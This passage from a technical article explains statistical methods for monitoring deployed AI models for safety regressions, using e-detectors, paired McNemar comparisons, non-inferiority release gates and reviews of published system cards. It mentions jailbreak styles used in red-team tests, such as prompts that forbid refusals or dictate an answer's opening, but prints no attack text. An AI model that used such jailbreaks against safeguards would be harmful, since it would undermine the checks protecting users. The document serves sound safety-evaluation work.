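The one-week difference is mostly due to chance, and the two methods usually perform about equally well for small changes. The EWMA is easier to read because it stays in percentage points. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compares charts for giving feedback to urology practices and favours the EWMA partly for this reason. The EWMA's main weakness is that it has no floor, so if the average is on the good side of the centre line when a regression begins, it has to move further to cross the limit.

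### Tests that allow constant checking

The stated false alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test holds only if the team runs the test once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Repeating the test after every batch raises that rate, because random variation can trigger an alarm each time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated pass-or-fail data to show how repeated checks increase the chance of error. An ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time met that standard when they checked it once. When they recalculated it as the data arrived, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. Dividing the 10% among the repeated checks kept the overall error rate within 10% but made the test much less sensitive.

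An anytime-valid test avoids this problem. Its false-alarm probability stays bounded however often the team looks. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys these tests and explains them in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model's failure rate is at most 1%. The bets double the gambler's money after each failure and multiply it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%, after each pass. If the failure rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is

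0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

In a game that is fair or worse for the gambler, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in such a game. A team can check the gambler's money after every response and raise an alarm if it ever reaches $20. If the failure rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the test runs forever.

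The gambler's money is a likelihood ratio, the probability of all the results so far at a 2% failure rate divided by their probability at 1%. Its logarithm is the CUSUM's sum without the floor at zero. Abraham Wald used the same ratio in the 1940s for the sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower boundary where the tester stops and accepts the original rate. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, Wald's test needs between 400 and 600 prompts on average, while a test with a fixed sample size needs about 1,000. A CUSUM works like a series of Wald tests, with a new one starting whenever the sum returns to zero.

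Betting can also produce a range of plausible failure rates. A team can set up a separate gambler against each possible rate and, at any moment, keep the rates whose gamblers have never reached $20. The resulting series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. If the true rate stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains it. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, which are valid only for a single check.

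### Detecting a change that comes late

A single gambler is slow to detect late changes. If the failure rate is 2% from the start, the gambler's money reaches $20 after about 830 prompts on average. But if the rate stays at 1% for the first 10,000 prompts, the gambler will typically have lost almost everything by then. If the rate then doubles to 2%, reaching $20 would take about 8,800 more prompts.

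Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting new bets all the time. In one version, a new gambler joins with $1 at every prompt, and the team tracks their combined money:

new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

Gamblers who join around the time of the change make money from the start, even though those who joined earlier may be nearly broke.

The team can choose the alarm threshold without simulation. After n prompts, the gamblers have brought in n dollars, so the average amount they have brought in by the alarm equals the average number of prompts before it, called the average run length. In a fair game, their average total at the alarm can't exceed that amount. Since the total at the alarm is at least the threshold, the average run length must be at least the threshold too. A threshold of $46,600 therefore guarantees an average of at least 46,600 prompts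 before a false alarm.

In the 1% example, this e-detector takes roughly 1,250 prompts to detect a doubling present from the start, compared with 1,030 for the calibrated CUSUM. Tracking only the richest gambler gives a CUSUM, and setting its threshold at $46,600 is also valid but very conservative, raising the delay to roughly 2,600 prompts. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined total when a team can't calibrate the threshold from past data.

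The guarantee holds as long as the model has at most a 1% chance of failing the next prompt, given everything seen so far. The results don't have to be independent, and the failure rate can vary. A team can meet this condition by drawing prompts at random from a large pool whose average failure rate is at most 1%. With a fixed list, the condition doesn't hold for prompts that the model fails more than 1% of the time, even if the list's average is 1%.

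E-detectors also work with any score that has known limits, which could include graded safety scores. Shin and colleagues tested one on the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team won or lost games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

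### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

A long average run length and a small probability of ever giving a false alarm are different guarantees. A CUSUM with an average run length of 46,600 prompts will eventually give a false alarm on an unchanged system. With 200 prompts a week, the chance of one in the first year is about 20%. A single gambler with a $20 threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one. The stronger guarantee makes late regressions much harder to detect:

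| Method | Guarantee for an unchanged system | Average delay if the rate doubles at the start | Average delay if it doubles after 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 4.8 | 46,600 prompts between false alarms, on average | 1,030 prompts | 1,030 or fewer |
| Single gambler, threshold $20 | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 830 prompts | about 8,800 |

An e-detector can also offer the stronger guarantee if later gamblers start with progressively less money, so that all the stakes add up to no more than $1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. This is much better than with a single gambler, but the delay still has no upper limit.

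An average run length also doesn't show when false alarms will come. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that flips a coin at the first reading. If the coin lands heads, the rule raises an alarm immediately; otherwise, it waits until the seventh reading. Its average run length is four readings, but half of its false alarms come at the first reading.

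A more realistic example uses a low threshold for the first reading and a higher one afterwards. The average run length is 100 readings, but the chance of a false alarm at the first reading is 10%. In return, the chart has a 39% chance of immediately detecting a one-standard-deviation shift present from the start, compared with 9% for an ordinary chart with the same average run length. It detects later shifts slightly more slowly, with an average delay of 11.5 readings instead of 10.8.

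The e-detectors that Shin and colleagues describe prevent this concentration of early alarms. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. A threshold of 46,600 therefore limits the chance in the first 1,000 prompts to 2.1%. The CUSUM with a head start exceeds that limit because most of its 7% risk comes soon after the restart.

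The right guarantee depends on how long the chart will run. If a team plans to monitor a hosted model for years, a long average run length is more practical, because the method must stay sensitive to late changes. If every release gets a new chart that lasts only a few weeks, the team can limit the probability of a false alarm during that period. Hubig and colleagues describe how to do this for hospitals. They simulate many unchanged sequences of the planned length, record the highest CUSUM value in each, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the sequences, for example, exceed it.

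That method controls false alarms but can't make up for a lack of data. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year missed real deteriorations. For a rare complication at these hospitals, a single case triggered an alarm, and the false-alarm rate was about 15% even when the target was lower.

### Ignoring changes that do no harm

The methods so far can detect changes that are real but too small to matter, especially when a team has a lot of data. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores them. They developed it for changes in the data a model receives, but the same procedure could compare failure rates before and after an update:

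1. Label a sample of results from the original conditions and calculate an upper confidence bound for the error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in the error rate that is acceptable.
3. As new labelled results arrive, update a lower confidence bound from a confidence sequence.
4. Give an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising an alarm when the increase is within the tolerance is at most 5%.

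In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images, tolerating a drop in performance of up to ten percentage points. Only changing the position of the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although to a human eye this was arguably the mildest distortion. In a test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced performance by more than the tolerance of five points. These results illustrate why it is better to measure errors directly than to raise an alarm whenever the inputs look different.

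The tolerances in these experiments were much larger than most safety teams could accept. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled results from the original conditions, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another five. A team that wants to detect an increase from 1% to 2% would need a tolerance well below one percentage point and many more labels.

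The test can also be slow to detect late changes, because it can track the average failure rate since monitoring began. If a model's failure rate is 1% for 1,000 prompts and then rises to 5%, the average takes another 1,000 prompts to reach 3%. To reduce this delay, the team can restart the test at each update, or start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any test does. The second option guarantees only a long average run length before a false alarm, because an unlimited number of tests will eventually produce one.

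### Monitoring with few or no human labels

The main practical obstacle is that the test needs a correct label for every result. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. They still use labelled data to choose a cutoff for high predicted error, then track the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds it.

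The second model doesn't need to be very accurate. In tests on data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still found between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives. The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that these false positives don't become more common after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, but a team without labels can't check it for its own system.

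This method is unsuitable for detecting safety regressions after an update, because its predictions depend only on the input. If a team sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, the predictions will be identical even if the new version answers every harmful request. The method could still help detect an increase in users' requests that a model handles badly.

A judge that reads the responses can detect a change in the model, but its own error rates may change when the model's style does. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many automatic labels with a few correct ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

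failure rate = automatic rate on the unlabelled responses + (human rate − automatic rate) on the labelled responses

Suppose a judge marks 6% of 1,500 responses as harmful. On another 100 responses, it marks 7% as harmful and people mark 4%. The people's rate is 3 points lower, so subtracting 3 points from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 3%. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as people correctly label a random sample of the current responses. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues also use earlier results to adjust how much the estimate relies on the judge, and they put the corrected estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

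The method was tested on a small language model that answered questions, with one correct label and 15 automatic labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate had passed the tolerance by step 280. The test with only correct labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method did so at about step 500. The quality of the automatic labels made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

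Those gains are useful but modest, and the experiment allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, much higher than the usual 5%. It also measured wrong answers, which were common. When only 1% of responses are harmful, a small human-labelled sample will often contain no failures, so the correction will be uncertain. The method's main advantage for monitoring updates is that people keep labelling new responses, so if a release changes the judge's error rates, the correction changes too, without a separate recalibration.

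### Monitoring individual responses

Sequential tests can also monitor a single response while a model is producing it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that work through tasks in several steps. After each step, another model scores the work so far. The test estimates how much more likely the sequence of scores is if the agent will fail than if it will succeed, and stops the agent when the evidence of failure is strong enough. On six datasets, it detected more failures than simpler methods, including a calibrated threshold on the raw scores.

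Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found a smaller difference when they compared two versions of E-valuator with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labelled examples to set the threshold so that it would flag no more than a chosen share of safe responses. On mathematical problems, harmful single responses and conversations with people trying to elicit harmful content, the simple rule was competitive and raised alarms earlier. One version of E-valuator detected more of the harmful conversations, while the simple rule detected more of the harmful single responses.

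The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors detected almost all the harmful single responses when they used a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations when they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

These results don't mean that a fixed threshold can replace a CUSUM for monitoring updates. Responses are short, and a team can calibrate a threshold on hundreds of complete ones that people have labelled as safe or harmful, but a deployed model produces one long series of test results. Few teams have hundreds of past updates with known effects to learn from. The threshold's guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the calibration examples, and they may not after an update.

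One clearly harmful response may be enough to justify stopping a conversation, but it can't show whether a model's failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. A team can use the threshold to stop individual responses and feed the resulting flags into a CUSUM. A rise in flags could come from a change in the model, the users' requests or the scoring model, so the team would still need to repeat a fixed test to find out which.

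## Comparing a new release with the one before it

A control chart needs a series of readings, but a developer deciding whether to ship a new release has only one. The developer can, however, run the old and new versions side by side and compare them prompt by prompt, an advantage that a weekly chart lacks.

In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same prompts in the same week through the same serving software, and one judge labels all the responses. This prevents a new judge or a busy server from looking like a difference between the versions. If the old version is no longer available, having the same judge relabel its stored responses removes differences between judges but not differences in serving.

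### Counting flips in both directions

Suppose a team sends 400 harmful prompts to each version, once each, and gets these results:

| | New version safe | New version harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 364 | 16 |
| Old version harmful | 4 | 16 |

The old version gave harmful responses to 20 of the 400 prompts (5%), and the new one to 32 (8%). The label was the same both times for 380 prompts, so only the other 20 are evidence of which version is worse. Of those, 16 went from safe to harmful and four from harmful to safe.

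McNemar's exact test, which dates from 1947, uses only those flips. If the versions were equally safe, each flip would be as likely to go in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4:

p = 2 × (C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4)) / 2²⁰ = 0.012

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 20. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this rise is. A test that treated the two sets of responses as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.085 and miss it.

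To estimate the size of a change, write b for the flips to harmful, c for the flips to safe and n for the number of prompts. Then

change in rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the rise is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1 points. If the samples were independent, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

The exact test can't flag a regression at the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six flips, even if all of them go from safe to harmful. Five such flips give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031.

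McNemar's test also requires a single label per prompt for each version. A team that collects several responses per prompt can use the majority label, but this discards information. If a prompt goes from no harmful responses in ten to four in ten, the majority label is "safe" both times. A better method is to subtract each prompt's old share of harmful responses from its new share, then average the differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

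### When the average stays the same

An update can change many responses without changing the overall rate. Suppose the next release also gives 32 harmful responses to the 400 prompts, but on 44 prompts the label has flipped, 22 in each direction. The attack success rate is still 8%, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. By category, the flips look like this:

| Category | Prompts | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe |
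|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| Copyright | 150 | 4 | 15 |
| Everything else | 200 | 5 | 6 |

The release got better at refusing copyright requests and worse at handling self-harm. The 13-to-1 split on self-harm has a p-value of 0.002, which is strong evidence of a decline even after correcting for testing several categories.

A team can also test whether there are more flips than usual, whatever their direction, by running the old version a second time and counting how many prompts flip between its two runs. Suppose 14 do, and nine of those also flipped in the comparison with the new release. That leaves 35 prompts that flipped only with the new release and five that flipped only in the rerun. If the release had changed nothing, these two groups would be about the same size, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 700,000. The release has clearly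 changed the system's behaviour, so someone should read the flipped responses.

A team could run fewer tests if it could predict which prompts were likely to flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for such a predictor in six updates to small open-weight models. It tested each model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the two versions' internal states or word probabilities differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics, while differences in word probabilities more often helped on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best across all the updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

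In the same study, the older models had each solved between 43 and 125 of the analyzed problems on one coding test, and their successors failed between 10 and 17 of those. Sheng and Lu did not test refusals, where flips may be easier or harder to predict. Until someone finds a reliable signal for flips in refusals, it is safest to rerun the whole prompt set.

### The paired design in practice

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used this design to test the serving shortcut that runs fewer of a model's subnetworks for each word. They compared two ways of serving the same weights, which is simpler than comparing two releases, but the statistics are the same. They sent 472 harmful requests to each of seven models in three forms: plainly worded, inside a jailbreak that forbids refusals, and inside a jailbreak that dictates the first words of the answer.

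Their four reruns of each unchanged model gave 84 comparisons in which nothing important had changed. The largest difference in attack success rate was 2.75 points, or 13 requests out of 472. Flips between unchanged runs usually came close to balancing. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, 17 went one way and 19 the other. But between two runs of GPT-OSS-20B, 12 went one way and 4 the other (p = 0.077). A developer who saw that split after an update might easily have attributed it to the update.

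The shortcut's effect on Qwen1.5-MoE was much larger than the noise. When requests used the jailbreak that forbids refusals, 101 responses changed from safe to harmful and the attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, which implies that only about 14 changed from harmful to safe. The rate stayed at 7.6% on plainly worded requests, so a release test with only those requests would have missed the regression.

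Pairing also reduced the amount of human review needed. For two of the models, annotators read both responses to every prompt on which the judge's label had flipped. Counting only clearly harmful responses, they found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with the judge's 18.4. Reviewing only the flips saves time because no other prompts affect the result, but it can't reveal changes the judge missed.

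### Showing that a release is no worse

McNemar's test starts by assuming that the two versions are equally safe, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. A p-value above 0.05 means the developer has not found a difference, but it is not evidence that the versions are equally safe, because a very small test will almost never detect a difference even if there is one.

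For example, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a wrapper of safety instructions and filters that revises itself in response to failures. GPT-5.3-Codex gave unsafe responses to 13.3% of attack prompts with the wrapper, up from 8.0% without it. Ten prompts changed from safe to unsafe and four from unsafe to safe (p = 0.18). The percentages imply 113 attack prompts, so a 90% interval for the change runs from about zero to almost 11 percentage points. The result is not statistically significant, but it is also compatible with the wrapper more than doubling the unsafe rate. Khan and colleagues did not treat it as reassuring, and pointed out that the rise appeared on every set of harmful requests.

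Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss of safety it would accept, and then has to disprove the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much. The new version passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the change is below the margin, so a version that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. With a margin of three points, the wrapper clearly fails.

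The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. With enough prompts, a rise of 0.5 points could have an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. That is a statistically significant regression, but the new release would still pass with a margin of one point.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a three-point margin to test SafeStart, their remedy for the serving shortcut. SafeStart runs the model's usual number of subnetworks for each token of the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, and fewer after that. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance and sent 889 new requests to three models. Attack success rates were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points higher than with the original models. The first two results passed, but the third, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, failed because its interval extended past three points.

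The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the margin. If the versions are equally safe and a share f of prompts flips between them, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of m takes about

n = 6.18 × f / m²

When 5% of prompts change outcome between releases, ruling out a three-point regression takes about 340 prompts, and ruling out a one-point regression takes about 3,100. Requiring developers to rule out a regression gives them a reason to run large tests, whereas looking for a significant difference rewards small tests because they are less likely to find one.

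The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, like a specification limit, and the developer should set it before seeing the results. It must also suit the baseline. A margin of three percentage points may be reasonable when a jailbreak already succeeds almost half the time, but it would let an attack success rate of 2% rise to nearly 5%. Small losses can also add up over several releases, as they can when a team keeps resetting a control chart. Each release therefore also needs a comparison with a fixed older version.

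### The GPT-5.5 system card

Developers publish many of their release comparisons in system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four versions on difficult conversations based on real use. The scores are the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies, so higher is better:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
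|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |

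OpenAI remeasured the older models instead of copying their scores from earlier cards, which is good practice. But it used the latest version of each, so the scores in the GPT-5.4 column may not apply to the model it first released under that name.

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score fell in six categories and rose in three. If the score in each category were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six falls would happen about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is not alarming. Some of the individual changes are more worrying. For example, the share of unsafe responses about self-harm rose from 1.3% to 4.1%.

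OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 and that regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. It doesn't say which regressions are significant. The table has no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the tests were large enough to rule out a serious regression.

In a later OpenAI card, the extremism scores are 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 safe responses out of 53. If GPT-5.5 was also tested on 53 prompts, its 92.5% means four unsafe responses, compared with none for GPT-5.4. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125 for four flips in one direction, so this drop would not be significant. The score would have had to fall to 88.7%, or six unsafe responses, to reach significance. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.5's unsafe rate would run from 3% to 18%. The sample size is only an inference, but it shows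 that "not significant" in a table like this one may be weak evidence that safety hasn't declined.

OpenAI traced the fall in the hate score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow these translations, but the test had counted them as failures. GPT-5.5 may still have behaved differently from GPT-5.4, perhaps by translating more of these texts, but the difference was not a safety regression. OpenAI left the uncorrected score in the table with a note.

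A team that checks only drops in the score will bias its comparison. Labelling errors can also raise a score, and those errors will go uncorrected. A fairer procedure is to review flips in both directions, without telling the reviewers which version wrote which response.

### Regressions in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) merged the hate and harassment categories and renamed violence "gore". It described the new models as similar to their predecessors except on gore. Combining overlapping categories may improve a test, but readers can no longer track the hate score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

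A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated ChatGPT models, defined "comparably" as having no statistically significant difference. It compared the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model. The scores again show the percentage of safe responses:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
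| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

OpenAI acknowledged significant changes on gore, sexual content and the simulated self-harm conversations. It treated sexual content involving minors as comparable because the score was only 1.7 points below June's. Since May, though, the share of unsafe responses in that category had risen from 0.9% to 7.8%. The June and August changes could each have passed as a small loss from the previous version. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all four tests, so whether August looks like a regression depends on the baseline.

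The self-harm result also depended on the type of test. The share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in the simulated conversations, where another model plays a user who tries to draw out bad responses over many turns. The score on OpenAI's standard self-harm test barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.4%. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable responses in an online trial with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulations may have exaggerated the problem, or long conversations about self-harm may have been too rare in the trial for an increase to show.

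All these scores are for models without OpenAI's additional safeguards. OpenAI applies a further filter for sexual content in ChatGPT, so users may not see the full effect of the model's regression. A developer that relies on such a filter should repeat the paired comparison with the filter on.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as generally similar to earlier models on safety, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these regressions, and with weaknesses in some areas of child safety, by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, rather than the models. It planned to address both problems in the training of future models.

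A system prompt is much quicker to change than a model's weights, but this one applies only to claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the model has to write its own instructions and test them. The new prompt counts as an update, so it also needs a comparison on harmless conversations, in case the model has become too reluctant to discuss suicide.

By September, OpenAI was publishing more of the statistics. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which Astra refused more often than its predecessors did. That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had instructed other models to write prompts that would defeat its past models.

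Suppose two versions are equally safe, and different jailbreaks succeed against each of them 5% of the time. If a team tests both versions using only jailbreaks that defeated the old one, the old version will fail almost all of them and the new one about 5%. A confidence interval can't correct for this, because it reflects only the number of prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were expected. It also tested Astra with attackers that adapt over several turns, and Astra again improved on earlier models. This second result is better evidence, because an adaptive attacker can look for weaknesses in whichever version it faces.

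Old jailbreaks remain useful for checking that past fixes still work, and OpenAI tested Astra on them for this purpose. But passing these tests doesn't show that a release has no new weaknesses.

### Automated release gates

Many teams automate the release decision with a gate, a program that runs the tests and blocks an update if the results break a rule. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes gates for companies that build products on someone else's model. The company writes down what its product requires, groups its test prompts by risk, and sets a threshold for each group. In one example, a code-writing assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests and have no security violations.

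Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models on 25 programming prompts and found failures that an overall score could have hidden, such as invalid or empty data files. But they acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, without statistical calibration. That is a serious gap for such a small test, because a model that violates a security rule on 5% of prompts would have a 28% chance of completing all 25 without a violation.

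Khan and colleagues' wrapper has a gate for its own revisions. At first, the gate accepted a revision only if the unsafe rate did not rise, refusals of harmless requests did not rise by more than a small tolerance, and at least one of the two improved. It rejected one early revision because the unsafe rate appeared to rise from 1.11% (one response in 90) to 1.12% (one in 89). Both versions had given one unsafe response, but a platform error had deleted one of the new version's results.

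Khan and colleagues changed the gate to compare only prompts with a result from both versions. The revision then passed, with the unsafe rate unchanged and refusals of harmless requests down from 33.3% to 26.7%. Matching ensures that both rates are calculated over the same prompts, but it could hide a regression if a new version crashes or times out mainly on difficult prompts, because those prompts are left out.

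The corrected gate still did not account for noise, and a later version of it rejected a revision because the number of harmful responses had risen from four to five. Suppose four prompts in a test each get a harmful response half the time from either version, and the rest never do. A rule that blocks any increase would reject a harmless update 36% of the time. If the update also made the model respond harmfully to a fifth prompt every time, the rule would still let the update through 36% of the time.

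A gate based on a non-inferiority margin can have three outcomes. It passes the update if the whole interval for the change is below the margin, and blocks it if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes the margin, the team runs more prompts. Because the team then checks the results more than once, the interval should come from a confidence sequence. The team also needs to decide in advance the maximum number of prompts and what happens if the interval still includes the margin at that point. For severe harms, the cautious choice is to keep the old version in service.

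## False alarms when many metrics are watched

A developer that tests ten categories of harm, with harmful and harmless prompts in each, through both its app and its programming interface, has 40 charts to watch. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed nine categories, so 40 is not an extravagant number. If nothing changes and the readings follow a normal curve, each weekly reading has a 0.27% chance of crossing three-sigma limits. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

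40 × 52 × 0.0027 = 5.6

although each chart alone gives one only about every seven years. If two real regressions a year also trigger alarms, about three-quarters of all alarms will be false.

Factories get more false alarms because they measure more often. Bzik (2024), an industrial statistician, describes a plant that charts 40 parameters on nine batches a day and averages nearly one false alarm a day, so only about 38% of days would pass without one.

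Charts that share a judge or a server tend to move together, so false alarms arrive in clusters, although the average stays at 5.6 a year. When several charts signal at once, the team should look for a shared cause before investigating any of them separately.

### Run rules

Western Electric's 1956 handbook added three rules to the three-sigma limit. A chart also gives an alarm if two of three consecutive readings are more than two standard errors from the centre line on the same side, if four of five are more than one standard error away on the same side, or if eight in a row are on the same side. In the first invented example, where the refusal rate fell to 86% in week 11, the four-of-five rule would have given an alarm in week 15, the same week as the CUSUM.

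The extra rules detect small changes much faster but also cause four times as many false alarms. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, worked out the run lengths exactly. The last column below is an alternative from Klein (2000), in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, which requires two readings in a row beyond 1.78 standard errors on the same side. All the figures are average numbers of readings until an alarm:

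| Change, in standard errors | Three-sigma rule | All four Western Electric rules | Two in a row beyond 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 92 | 370 |
| 1 | 44 | 9 | 26 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If the team applied all four rules to 40 weekly charts, it would get about 23 false alarms a year. *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules* (Riaz, Mehmood and Does, 2011) concludes that combining all the rules causes too many false alarms for practical use unless each rule's limits are adjusted.

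Klein's rule makes that adjustment. If p is the chance that a reading from an unchanged process falls beyond the limit on one side, the average run length is (1 + p) / (2p²). Setting p to 3.74% gives an average of 370 readings, the same as the three-sigma rule, and Klein's rule detects changes of up to about 2.6 standard errors sooner. Klein acknowledges that an EWMA does better still, detecting a one-standard-error change in about ten readings.

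Software can also implement these rules incorrectly. A two-of-three rule has to require at least two of the three readings to be beyond the line, not exactly two. Riaz and colleagues show that when the rule requires exactly two, its chance of an alarm on a chart of variance was 44% when the true variance doubled, but only 0.4% when it rose tenfold, because all three readings were then usually beyond the line.

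### Five ways to have fewer false alarms

To compare the remedies, suppose each of the 40 charts uses 400 prompts and has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An update either worsens one rate by 4.5 points (three standard errors) or worsens all 40 by 1.5 points (one standard error). The table gives the chance of an alarm in the first week, assuming independent, normally distributed readings:

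| Method | False alarms a year | One rate worsens by 4.5 points | All 40 worsen by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 5.6 | 50% | 60% |
| Limits at 3.5 standard errors | 1.0 | 31% | 22% |
| Family-wise correction | 2.6 | 41% | 41% |
| False discovery rate control | 2.6 | 42% | 44% |
| One multivariate chart | 2.6 | 25% | 95% |
| Confirmation run | 2.6 | 72% | 68% |

Wider limits are the simplest remedy, and the one Bzik recommends. The team picks a multiplier above three that keeps the number of false alarms manageable, but never one that puts the limit close to a known point of failure. If the team fixes enough problems, it can narrow the limits again.

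A family-wise correction sets the multiplier from a target false-alarm probability for the whole set of charts. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in a week, the Bonferroni correction gives each of the 40 charts a 0.125% chance, which puts the limits at 3.23 standard errors.

Neither remedy works if the standard error is wrong. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports an extreme case from model training, in which researchers set alarm thresholds using two healthy runs and tested them on a third. All three such trials produced false alarms, even with thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations, because healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within each run. A team that estimates noise from repeated tests on one afternoon could get false alarms the following week for the same reason.

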